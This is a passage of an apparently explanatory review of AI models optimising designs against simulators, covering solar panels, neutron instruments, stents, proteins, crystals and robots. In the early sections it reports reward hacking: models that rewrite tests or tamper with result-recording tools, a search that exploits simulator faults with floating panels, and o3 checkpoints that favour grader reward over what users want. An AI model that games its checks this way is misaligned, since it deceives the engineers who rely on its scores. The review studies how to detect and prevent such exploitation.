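Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at about the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. In this direct test, the larger model did not over-optimise more. The test covered only two models, both small by current standards, and measured each one's divergence from its own starting point.

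Later work has narrowed what we can conclude from these curves. A peak followed by a decline is only one of the patterns that Khalaf and colleagues' proof allows. Developers now also train models against automatic checks, such as software tests. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, Wang, Tian and colleagues describe models that rewrite the tests or tamper with the tools that record their results. A curve fitted to gradual changes in writing cannot predict when a model will do this. Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to get worse as models become more capable, but they present their explanation for this as a hypothesis.

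Applying these curves to engineering would require new measurements. In the protein experiments, the true score was still improving at the highest optimisation pressure tested, and the water designs' true scores also kept improving as gradient descent continued. A decline might have appeared with more pressure or a larger design space. The proteins also came from a fixed family, which limited how far any search could go.

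### Do more capable designers drift further?

The answer depends on what makes the designer more capable.

Researchers have tested the effect of optimising harder on physical designs, and the protein experiments provide the best evidence. Stronger optimisation moved the proteins into regions where the model had less data, while their true quality improved. The molecule experiments also increased the amount of search, but they included no measured activities and no clear measure of distance from the data, so they don't show whether longer searches made the predictions worse.

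Allen and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker search algorithm on physical design, using a solver to evaluate the results. The stronger algorithm found better designs, including some very different from the training examples. This shows that a stronger search can succeed far from the training data, but they did not measure whether its designs lay further from the data than the weaker algorithm's.

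**More reinforcement learning.** No published experiment appears to have trained an AI designer for longer and then measured how far its physical designs move from a simulator's tested cases. The closest evidence concerns which goal a model pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

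If the same tendency applied to engineering, a designer with more training might use its knowledge of a simulator's flaws to raise its score rather than to avoid a bad design. This would matter most when the designer knows that the simulated score differs from real performance. But the experiment involved no simulator or physical design, and the researchers deliberately created the conflict between grader and user. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about motives and does not measure drift.

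Researchers have compared weaker and stronger AI models on the same simulator, but have measured only how their designs perform in simulation. In *ArtifactArena*, Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to design the bodies and control programs of fighting robots for a fixed arena in the physics simulator MuJoCo. When the models designed without feedback, the share of attempts that produced a robot fit to compete ranged from 2 per cent for the weakest model to 91 per cent for the best.

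Tiwary and colleagues ranked the robots by their match results and warned that a robot that wins in MuJoCo may not work in reality. They replayed the final matches from new random starting positions and got almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.984), so luck did not determine the order. The replays don't test whether MuJoCo predicted the robots' behaviour correctly, because both sets of matches used the same physics.

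Independent attempts without feedback produced a median of 19 structurally distinct designs per model, compared with 12 when models revised their robots after seeing results. This suggests that feedback reduced the variety of designs. The less varied set could still have moved further from anything engineers have tested, since these counts don't measure that distance.

No comparison published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report both the strength of the designer and either the error on its designs or their distance from the simulator's validated domain. Reports on related work often lack the information needed for such a comparison. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI-written programs for robots, laboratories and industrial equipment, and found that reports rarely state how well simulated results carry over to reality.

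Researchers could begin to fill this gap with the robots from the arena, which Tiwary and colleagues have released. They could run each robot in a second simulator with more detailed contact physics, or build a sample of them, and record how much performance falls. They should compare robots from weaker and stronger models that had the same score in MuJoCo, as Langevin and colleagues did with molecules. If the stronger models' robots still lost more performance, the difference would come from how those models design. If the loss depended only on the original score, it would come from selecting high-scoring robots, whichever model had designed them.

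## AI agents observed designing against simulators

Several studies from 2026 describe what language models did when a simulator scored their designs. Researchers chose which of these few cases to report, so the cases can't show how often agents exploit a simulator's errors. Most of the studies checked the designs only in simulation, using either the original simulator or a second one.

### Solar panels that floated

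Michael Brenner, Lizzie Dorfman and John Platt of Google published the solar-panel study, *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, in May 2026. A flat panel on a roof catches little light in the morning and evening, when the sun is low. In 2012 another team showed, with calculations and experiments, that panels arranged in three dimensions can collect several times as much energy from the same area of roof. One of their designs was an open cube with a floor and four walls. Brenner and colleagues corrected some small errors in the 2012 team's physics-based simulator and used it to set up a search for better designs.

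The simulator follows the sun across Boston on 21 June 2011 in six-minute steps and counts only direct sunlight. At each step it traces a ray from every small patch of panel towards the sun to see whether another panel is in the way. It then calculates how much light the patch absorbs at that angle and follows the reflected light for one bounce.

The designs came from a tree search driven by a language model. The model reads a program that generates a panel layout, along with the layout's score, and writes a modified program that might score higher. Because it rewrites the program instead of adjusting a fixed list of numbers, it can change the shape almost freely.

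The first search found layouts that collected about four times as much energy as a flat plate. Some panels hung in mid-air, which let slanting light pass underneath and reach other panels. After the researchers prohibited floating panels, the search found layouts made of slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The researchers also describe layouts that extended outside the permitted box to avoid shadows.

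| Exploit | Fault behind the high score | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Floating panels | Missing physics: the simulator calculates light but not support or weight | Penalise any panel that is not connected to the ground through other panels |
| Slivers and stacked panels | Numerical resolution: rays passed through solid panels without registering a shadow | Penalise overlaps |
| Panels outside the box | Neither: the scoring code did not enforce a rule of the task | Enforce the boundary |

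A more precise ray tracer would expose the slivers, but it would still accept the floating panels, because its light calculations may be correct. An engineer could perhaps mount such panels on thin posts that cast little shadow, but the patch rules this out too, because it counts only connections between panels.

Google's coding agent, Antigravity, examined the high-scoring layouts with a human expert and wrote the patches. Floating panels are easy to recognise in a picture, but this kind of inspection would probably miss the bracket arm that buckles, because the arm would look ordinary.

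Most of the apparent gain disappeared after the patches. The best layout with five times the flat plate's panel area was then a box open to the south with a dividing wall inside. It yielded 2,330.5 milliwatt-hours (mW·h) over the day, 2.9 per cent more than the open cube, which has the same panel area and yielded 2,265.3 mW·h. The flat plate yielded 1,012.3 mW·h. The box therefore produced 2.30 times as much energy as the flat plate and the cube 2.24 times as much, compared with about 4 times for the floating design. Energies this small imply a base a few centimetres wide, although the paper describes one of 20 metres.

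With up to 20 times the flat plate's area allowed, the yield was slightly lower, at 2,314.1. The partitions in that layout tilt 19 degrees, the angle between the noon sun and the vertical in Boston on the one day the simulator scored. In December that angle is about 66 degrees.

Brenner and colleagues do not report building any of the final designs or checking them in a second simulator. The 2012 experiments tested other shapes. The remaining 2.9 per cent could therefore be a real improvement or include another unnoticed error.

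### Testing the score before trusting it

A search can also exploit faults outside the simulator. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) introduces an environment in which language models design instruments that guide neutron beams. A physics-based simulator called McStas traces the neutrons through each design. In one task, the designer sets the radii of two pinholes to get as many neutrons as possible from a sample onto a detector. Only the neutrons that the sample deflects are useful, so a small plate called the beamstop blocks those that go straight through.

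Opening both pinholes as wide as possible passed 8 of 25 test cases, one of them with 11,992 times the required signal. The beam had become wider than the beamstop, so undeflected neutrons leaked around it. McStas simulated their paths correctly, but the score wrongly counted them as signal. Finding this exploit did not require a clever designer, since Ding and Do tried the widest pinholes without using an AI model. Of 35 stored designs that they had treated as optimal, 22 turned out to leak.

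They found nine such failures in their scoring and task generation, mostly through their own checks and not by catching an agent. They then required each family of tasks to pass three kinds of probe before they would believe an AI model's score on it:

- They look for a single fixed design that passes many different cases.
- They try simple rules that copy numbers from the task description or put them into a textbook formula.
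- Where the task is to match a target, they apply the solution of each case to all the others.

They reject a family if a copying rule works or if a fixed design might pass more than 20 per cent of cases, after allowing for sampling error. Success with a physics formula does not disqualify a family, but they report it for comparison.

In one rejected family, reinforcement learning raised a small model's pass rate from 18.0 to 98.7 per cent. This was weak evidence of better design skill, because a rule that copied two limits from the task description passed 96.3 per cent. The probes also have to search thoroughly. On the pinhole tasks, the best fixed design on a coarse grid passed 12 per cent of cases, but one between the grid points passed 51 per cent.

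Another of their checks uses a conservation law. Lenses, mirrors and pinholes cannot concentrate a beam beyond a limit set by the brightness of its source, so the intensity at a detector is at most

I = Φ × A × Ω × Δλ,

where Φ is the source's brightness, A the detector's area, Ω the range of directions it accepts and Δλ the range of wavelengths. The environment rejects any design that exceeds this limit by more than 10 per cent. This requires no measurements of similar designs. A comparable limit for solar panels, based on the sunlight that crosses the box, could catch stacked panels that absorb the same light repeatedly. But such a limit would not catch the leaking neutrons, which really did come through the pinholes.

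The remaining tasks require the model to match the beam produced by a hidden design, so extreme values earn nothing. On one of these tasks, reinforcement learning raised the small model's success rate from 11.3 to 76.7 per cent. Ding and Do then simulated its 230 successful designs again with three new sets of random neutrons. Of these designs, 80 per cent passed all three times and 5 per cent failed all three, so some successes had depended on numerical noise.

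Training for longer did not always help. The model passed 50.0 per cent of another set of test cases after 120 training steps, 73.0 per cent after 220 and 56.7 per cent after 340, even though its reward in training kept rising. These cases used longer neutron guides than the training cases did, but the same simulator scored both. The decline therefore shows that the model's skill carried over less well to new cases, but not that its designs had moved further from McStas's validated domain. Nobody built these designs either, and the simulations used ideal detectors and ignored gravity.

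### Looking for exploits and finding none

In *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (March 2026), van Dijk and Vrkic reported no exploitation of this kind when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simulator scores. Their benchmark covers 14 fields and has three types of scoring program: those that solve an exact mathematical problem, those that solve a simplified scientific model, and those that use empirical formulas fitted to data. They expected exploitation mainly in the third type.

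One of the training tasks was to modify a drug molecule so that its predicted properties met certain targets. The success rate rose from 30 to 41 per cent. As evidence that the model had not exploited the predictor, the paper reports that its molecules were chemically valid and drug-like. But the predictor can still be badly wrong about a valid molecule, and the paper does not describe comparing the predictions with measurements or with a second predictor.

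The task also offered few opportunities to exploit the program. Several properties, such as molecular weight and the number of rings, follow directly from the structure, so the program cannot get them wrong. The model also had to reach set targets instead of pushing a property as high as possible. The result is therefore weak evidence about searches for extreme values of an uncertain property, and van Dijk and Vrkic warn that empirical predictors can still be exploited.

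They consider the scores from the other two types trustworthy. That is true for a purely mathematical problem, but a program can solve a simplified model exactly and still omit physics that matters for the real object, as the solar simulator did. They acknowledge that results from their simplified simulators may not hold in more detailed ones.

Some studies could not have observed certain failures. In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed layouts for particle detectors. Before scoring a layout, the program moved any part that broke the stated limits back inside them. This made the search more stable, but the final scores do not show how often the models broke those limits.

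### A stent in two simulators

A comparison with a higher-fidelity model can reveal errors that inspection misses. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a stent, a small metal mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors squeeze the stent onto a balloon, move it into position and inflate the balloon. This stent is made of a magnesium alloy, which gradually dissolves in the body but tolerates less stretching than the metals in permanent stents. The strain is greatest in the 60 bends of the mesh.

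OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could set about 1,650 values describing the stent's shape and run up to 15 simulations, including one of the original design. It rarely set all the values separately, and most of its designs used two or three bend shapes, which take only 27 to 40 values to describe. The score was the 90th percentile of the strains in the bends, so only six bends could exceed it. The new stent also had to open as wide as the original, within a small tolerance, and use no more metal.

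Starostina and colleagues closed some loopholes in advance. For example, they limited how many millimetres the stent could shorten as it expands, rather than the percentage. In early trials the model had proposed longer stents, which shorten by a smaller percentage without being any better.

GPT-6 Astra first worked on the stent while the researchers were still developing the system. One design from those sessions reduced the score by 25 per cent. A researcher had earlier helped to build a more detailed model of this stent, which GPT-6 Astra had no access to. That researcher then ran the new design and the original through the detailed model.

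| | Simulator used for the search | Higher-fidelity model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps simulated | Expansion and springing back | Squeezing, release and expansion |
| Alloy | Mg-4Y-3Gd | ZX10 |
| Damage and reversed loads | Left out | Included |
| Time per run | About 2 hours | 17 to 39 hours |
| Change in 90th percentile of strain | 25% lower | 14% lower |

Other measures in the higher-fidelity model also improved. The most strained bend had 24 per cent less strain, and the most damaged spot had 63 per cent less damage at full expansion. Improvements this consistent would be unlikely if the whole gain had come from an error found only in the faster simulator.

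The drop from 25 to 14 per cent is harder to interpret. When Starostina and colleagues rebuilt practically identical designs with new grids, the score changed by at most about 2 per cent of its original value, so noise from rebuilding the grid does not explain the drop. The search may have favoured designs that the faster simulator overrated. But the two models also measure different things, because one includes squeezing and damage and uses a different alloy. A design could be equally good in reality and still show a smaller reduction in strain after squeezing.

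The researchers could separate these explanations by running some ordinary variants of the stent through both models and checking whether the variants' gains shrink as much. Langevin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for molecules. Ten such runs would take up to about 16 days if run one after another.

The higher-fidelity model also showed drawbacks that the search could not have considered, because its simulator left out squeezing. The new design needed about 16 per cent more force to squeeze, and some facing tips touched when it was fully compressed. It also spread the strain over more metal. By full expansion, 8.6 per cent of its metal had passed the damage level at which small holes begin to join up, compared with 7.0 per cent in the original.

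The comparison also does not show that the stent would work. The worst spot reached that damage level at a diameter of 16.1 mm in the new design and 15.2 mm in the original. The stent has to expand to about 23 mm, so both versions would begin to fail too early in this alloy. Starostina and colleagues report no physical test of the new design.

In a new run with the finished system, GPT-6 Astra reduced the score by 32 per cent. Nobody ran this later design through the higher-fidelity model. It has different proportions from the original, including struts a fifth longer, so we can't infer from the earlier check how much of the reduction would remain in that model.

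Such a check also works only if the second model includes the physics that the first lacks. For example, two stent models that both ignore the vessel wall could agree and both be wrong.

### Staying inside the material data

The stent study also makes a rare direct comparison of how far two designers moved outside a simulator's calibration range. The material data for the search simulator end at a plastic strain (permanent stretching) of 0.177. Beyond that, the simulator holds the stress constant however far the metal stretches.

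Starostina and colleagues gave the same original stent and the same number of simulations to Tosca, a conventional program that improves a shape in small steps. Tosca's third design was its best, with a 10 per cent lower score and no metal strained beyond the range of the data. In later designs, the peak stress that Tosca was set to reduce fell to 39 per cent below its starting value, but strain in areas it could not reshape reached 0.47, about 2.7 times the highest strain in the data. Those areas were not part of Tosca's target, and the simulator would not have shown stress rising there anyway.

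GPT-6 Astra had more physical knowledge than Tosca and more freedom to change the proportions. Its best design kept all the metal within the range of the data and achieved a much larger improvement. The comparison was unequal because the researchers had told GPT-6 Astra where the data ended and given it detailed results, while Tosca had a narrower target. They also think an expert might get better results from Tosca with different settings.

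A small trial supports the idea that physical knowledge helps. The simulator holds the stent at three artificial points to stop it sliding, which adds strain nearby. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same numbers without saying that they described a stent, it moved a link away from one of the affected bends. This avoided the artificial strain but brought no gain, and it made the stent shorten 66 per cent more. When told the part was a stent, the model proposed stronger bends instead. This was one call to the model, so it is only an illustration.

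### What stronger models do when the simulator is wrong

Stronger models are often better at satisfying limits they have been told about. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) gave 11 combinations of model and software the same 16 open-ended design tasks, mainly for optical chips. Its program rebuilt every final design and checked its geometry, connections and operating limits. Of 176 designs, 70 failed these checks. The weakest combination produced 2 valid designs, while GPT-6 Astra produced all 16.

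GPT-6 Astra had received warnings about 148 trial designs, so the checks probably helped it as much as its own knowledge did. The checks cover only problems that experts anticipated, and Momeni and colleagues note that a design that passes may behave differently in a physical experiment. Only two of GPT-6 Astra's 16 valid designs met their performance targets.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested what models do when nobody tells them about a fault. It asked nine models to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. Each model received data from one heating experiment, designed up to four more, and fitted a simulator to the results. It then had to estimate each property and give a range it was 95 per cent sure contained the true value. The "real" plate was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the true values.

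The current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did well when the supplied simulator sometimes used steps that were too coarse. Missing physics was much harder to handle. For instance, the simulator assumed the plate was a single piece with constant conductivity, when the plate might contain a glued joint or conduct heat better when hot. The table shows how three models, including two Claude models from Anthropic, performed at their default settings when physics was missing.

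| Model | True value inside the stated range | Named the missing effect | Ran a gentle heating experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% |

The ranges of the three open-weight models contained the true value in only 20 to 38 per cent of cases.

Gentle heating keeps the plate near room temperature, where conductivity hardly changes, so the simulator's assumption of constant conductivity is nearly correct. In one example, the true conductivity was 0.70. GPT-6 Astra included gentle experiments and reported 0.70 (range 0.68 to 0.72), while Claude Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly every time and reported 1.2 (range 0.80 to 1.75). Even when GPT-6 Astra did not name the missing effect, its ranges contained the true value 82 per cent of the time.

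The two most accurate models therefore moved their experiments towards conditions where the simulator worked, not away from its validated domain. They had a reason to do this because Weston and colleagues scored them against the truth and penalised confident errors heavily, whereas the solar search was rewarded only for simulated energy.

A model could also predict accurately with the wrong material properties. Whenever physics was missing, the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra all gave ranges that contained the result of a further experiment at three times the permitted power and duration. An evaluator who checked only that prediction would have missed the wrong conductivities.

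Some of the weaker results came from how much the models reasoned. With reasoning at its second-highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ranges that contained the truth 97 per cent of the time, but it wrote about 47,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task instead of 3,500. Qwen3.8, an open-weight model, wrote about 70,000 and reached only 38 per cent. Advice helped less. Telling three Claude models to widen their ranges changed nothing. Telling them to look for conditions where the simulator was accurate reduced Claude Opus 5.5's typical error by a factor of 2.5 but also narrowed the model's ranges, which then contained the truth only 4 percentage points more often.

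## Designs that were built and measured

The check on the stent could only show whether two simulators agreed. To find out whether a simulator is right about a new design, someone has to make the design and measure it. Researchers have done this with proteins, crystals, a walking robot and antennas.

### Proteins optimised against AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts the shape from the sequence. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of measured structures, and does not solve physical equations.

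In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (2022), Wicky, Milles and colleagues used AlphaFold2 to invent proteins in which several identical chains form a ring. They started from a random sequence and searched for changes that increased the ring's symmetry and AlphaFold2's confidence in its prediction. Most searches settled on a well-defined shape within a few hundred steps.

Wicky and colleagues chose 150 high-scoring designs and produced them in bacteria. Almost none dissolved in useful amounts. Of the few that partly dissolved, none had both the right number of chains and the expected type of fold. The researchers suspected that the search had found sequences with unrealistic physical properties that AlphaFold2 still rated highly.

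They then kept the shapes but discarded the sequences, and used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape. They used AlphaFold2 only to check whether the new sequences would fold correctly. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 dissolved well, 50 were about the right size, and a stricter measurement confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21. The median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* describes applying the same method to failed designs from Rosetta, an older design program.

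Unfamiliar shapes can't explain the first failure, because the redesigned proteins had the same shapes. The second attempt used sequences from another model, and AlphaFold2 scored only dozens of them per shape instead of hundreds, which gave fewer chances to exploit its errors. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

Checking the designs with a second predictor would have given a warning. When Wicky and colleagues ran the sequences through RoseTTAFold2, it did not confidently predict the structures of most of the original designs, but it did so for almost all the redesigned ones.

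They also tried to crystallise 19 of the redesigned proteins and solved the structures of seven. For each of the seven, the table lists the error, which is the typical distance in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) between the predicted and measured positions of the backbone atoms. It also lists the similarity to the closest known assembly, on a scale from 0 to 1, where values below 0.5 usually mean a different fold.

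| Design | Chains | Similarity to closest known assembly | Error (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 065 | 2 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 068 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 062 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 135 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 109 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 136 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 104 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The error generally increased as the structures became less familiar, with only one pair out of order. But the three two-chain proteins have the largest errors, so the type of structure could also explain the pattern. Even the largest of these errors is shorter than a carbon-carbon bond. For three giant rings with similarities of only 0.41 to 0.49, the errors were 0.81 to 2.30 Å. Those structures are much larger, and the microscope images were less sharp. One of the rings was designed to have six chains, but later predictions favoured five, and the real ring has five.

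### Crystals that came out disordered

Materials databases each list around 100,000 compounds that physics-based calculations predict to be stable. The calculations use density functional theory to find the energy of a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. A compound counts as stable if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tested such predictions by mixing and heating powders and identifying the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

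Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They accepted only three of the 58 targets as correctly made, and other chemists had already reported all three. Among the 36 results that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, 18 had very poor fits to the data, and 24 showed no evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order. Chemists already knew disordered versions of most of these compounds, in which different elements share the same crystal positions at random.

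One example is Mg₃NiO₄, in which the calculation gave magnesium and nickel atoms separate, regular positions. That order would produce an extra diffraction peak near 21 degrees, which is missing from the data. The spacing of the atoms also matches a random mixture. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure, with repeat lengths of 4.214 and 4.172 Å. A mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom should therefore have a repeat length of about

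0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.203 Å,

and the sample's was 4.203 Å. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team later reanalysed the patterns by hand. Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* confirms 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes, calls the other four inconclusive, and explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform. The corrected count of 36 out of 57 targets includes partially disordered versions.

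This dispute is partly about definitions. A partially disordered version of the compound may be good enough if the goal is to make a useful powder, but it counts as a failure in a test of the simulator, because the calculation predicted a different arrangement of atoms. The two groups also disagree about the facts. Szymanski and colleagues say that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern well only by including the target compound, while Leeman and colleagues think that known compounds explain the data in nearly all cases.

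A failed synthesis doesn't necessarily mean the prediction was wrong either. Only 30 per cent of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their target. Of the 17 targets it never obtained, the team blamed slow reactions for 11 and errors in the calculations for three. For example, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. According to the calculations, LaMnO₃ is highly unstable, but chemists make it routinely.

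### A test with a stricter definition

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) published a more careful test in November, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. For each of 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly stable, they melted the elements together with an electric arc and compared the product with ordered and disordered models.

| Outcome | Compounds |
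|---|---|
| Ordered structure with the lowest predicted energy | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same composition | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, product not identified | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered compounds were in older literature that was missing from the databases. For three of the ten disordered ones, the measurement could not rule out the predicted order. Two of these three contain iron and cobalt, which scatter X-rays almost identically because they differ by only one electron.

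The effect of temperature is large enough that leaving it out matters. When two elements mix at random in equal shares, the disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Molybdenum and iridium occupy half the positions in the predicted compound Hf₂MoIr, so mixing them would lower the free energy by about 38 meV per atom. One database lists the ordered compound as stable by only 12 meV per atom. Mixing also requires energy, so these figures don't prove that the disordered form is more stable. After a week at 1,000 °C, the real sample still showed no ordering of molybdenum and iridium.

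The databases are also inconsistent about stability. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one, 14 were stable according to one database and unstable according to another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three criteria were good at separating the compounds that formed from those that did not. The compound should be stable in one particular database, its structure should not be prone to distort on its own, and a model trained on known compounds should predict less than a 20 per cent chance that it is disordered. Eight of the 11 compounds that met all three criteria formed, and none of the other 23 did. The result is promising, but the criteria come from these same 34 compounds, so they need to be tested on new ones.

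### An AI-generated compound with a known relative

Microsoft's MatterGen is a generative model that proposes crystal structures with requested properties. To demonstrate the model, its developers synthesised one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, and reported that the product was disordered.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound belongs to a series of tantalum–chromium oxides known since 1971. One member, with equal amounts of the two metals, was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty. The check did not detect the match because the model had proposed an ordered structure and the listed one was disordered.

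The original analysis also assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is impossible and affects the estimated composition. In Juelsholt's own fit, tantalum makes up 43 per cent of the metal atoms, which is closer to the known compound's 50 per cent than to the design target of 33 per cent. Juelsholt cautions that the 43 per cent figure could also be wrong, because the details of the instrument are unknown. The sample's measured bulk modulus, its resistance to compression, was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound.

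These disputes bear on whether AI designers move far from the tested cases. MatterGen's compound and many of the A-Lab's targets were closer to known materials than they first appeared. An evaluator who measures novelty by comparing ordered structures may therefore overestimate how far a designer has moved and miss the effect that makes the prediction fail.

### A robot that walked a third as far

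Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used an evolutionary search to find controllers that make a four-legged robot walk in a straight line. The robot's body stayed the same, so only its movements could take it outside the conditions that the simulator predicted well. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* summarises the results:

| Search | Distance in simulation | Distance on the real robot | Shortfall |
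|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 1.29 m | 0.41 m | 68% |
| With some trials on the real robot | 1.19 m | 1.09 m | 8% |

The second search used their "transferability approach", described in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013). The search occasionally runs a candidate controller on the real robot and measures how much its behaviour differs from the simulation. A surrogate model fitted to these differences estimates how well untested controllers will transfer to the robot. The search then looks for controllers that walk far in simulation and have a small estimated difference.

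The winning controller walked 8 per cent less far in simulation than the controller that scored best there, but 2.7 times as far in reality. The simulator's best score was therefore a poor guide to the best real gait, although a gait with nearly the same score transferred well.

This method learns where the simulator's errors are large so that the search can avoid those regions. It doesn't correct or explain the errors, and it could reject an excellent gait that the simulator predicts badly. It is practical for a walking robot because each trial takes seconds. The figures describe one controller from each search, so they show that the gap can be large but not how large it usually is.

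### Antennas and radio chips

NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched on 22 March 2006, carried antennas designed by evolutionary search. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes two search programs that represented the antenna's shape differently. Engineers built the best antenna from each program. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues compared the performance of both antennas with that of a contractor's hand-designed helical antenna.

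The mission's requirements changed while the antennas were being tested for flight. The engineers changed little more than the scoring rules and ran the searches again. Within a month, according to NASA Tech Briefs, they had designed, built and tested two new antennas. One of these designs became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

Approval for flight shows that the antenna met its requirements. This is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than agreement between predicted and measured values, because a design with a comfortable margin can perform differently than predicted and still pass. But it shows that a search that allows unusual shapes can produce working hardware.

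Engineers have since applied similar ideas to radio chips, which they usually design by adjusting a familiar layout over many simulations. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes generating the metal structures directly from the required electrical behaviour with deep learning. Karahan, Liu and colleagues extend the approach to higher frequencies in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*. *AI-Enabled Inverse Design of Harmonic Terminated mmWave PAs and Frequency Doublers* demonstrates a related method on two circuits.

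Tests of an amplifier chip are most informative when engineers measure its metal structures separately. The complete amplifier also contains transistors, which engineers usually model with formulas fitted to measurements. Even if the whole amplifier performs as predicted, an error in the simulation of the metal structures may have cancelled an error in the transistor model.

### Do the governing equations explain the successes?

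An antenna simulator solves Maxwell's equations, which describe the electric and magnetic fields around a conductor of any shape. It needs few other inputs, mainly the properties of the metal and its surroundings. Bending a wire into an unfamiliar shape doesn't change how the metal conducts. Because the equations are trusted and the local conditions are familiar, a strange antenna should work about as well as it does in simulation, provided that the simulation grid is fine enough and the workshop bends the wire accurately.

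Whether a simulator used trusted equations does not explain which designs succeeded. Density functional theory rests on quantum mechanics, but the crystal calculations that used it failed mainly where they left out random mixing and temperature. Robot simulators use Newton's laws, and the robot's error may have come from the contact between its feet and the floor, which simulators usually approximate crudely. AlphaFold2 has no governing equations, yet its predictions for several unfamiliar shapes were accurate to about an ångström once another model supplied the sequences.

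A better explanation is that designs work as predicted when the simulator includes everything that strongly affects the result and the search hasn't favored designs that the simulator gets wrong. Governing equations help with the first condition because an engineer can more easily list what the simulator omits and then estimate the size of each omission, as with the entropy of the mixed crystal. AlphaFold2 has no comparable list of omitted physics, so a second predictor or a laboratory test is more important.

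### How the choice of designs changes the success rate

A success rate depends heavily on which designs researchers choose to build. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite two earlier tests of predicted compounds. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 they attempted, while another team made none of 15. Gautier's team had chosen a well-understood chemical family and compounds with large predicted stability margins. Their six purest products were stable by at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the median for the eight compounds that formed in the 2026 test.

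The same happens with proteins. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that when researchers used AlphaFold's confidence to choose which designs to make, the success rate for proteins that bind a target rose by a factor of 8 to 30. AlphaFold was useful as a filter on another method's designs, although it had failed as the objective of a long search. The filter changed which proteins researchers made in the laboratory without improving any individual protein.

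The success rate also depends on which designs are counted. In the protein-ring project, Wicky and colleagues examined 30 designs with the most reliable methods and confirmed the intended number of chains in 27 of them, or 90 per cent. But they had tested 192 designs in total, so the confirmed successes were 14 per cent of those, though some of the designs without a reliable measurement may also have been correct. Both percentages are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first could think the method almost always works.

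Testing only the selected designs also can't show how many good designs a filter rejects. Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 designs and a team builds the best 50, of which 25 work. If 10 per cent of the other 950 would also have worked, the filter has raised the success rate from 12 to 50 per cent but discarded 95 of the 120 good designs. The team can estimate this loss only by building some of the rejected designs, preferably chosen at random.

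## Trials of methods that keep designs in tested conditions or extend the tests

A filter applied after a search can only choose among the designs the search found. Researchers have also built filters into the search, so that a design outside the tested cases receives no reward. Others let the search go beyond the tested cases and then measure some of the designs it finds there. Each approach leads to missed designs, lower scores or extra tests.

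### Limits on molecule generators

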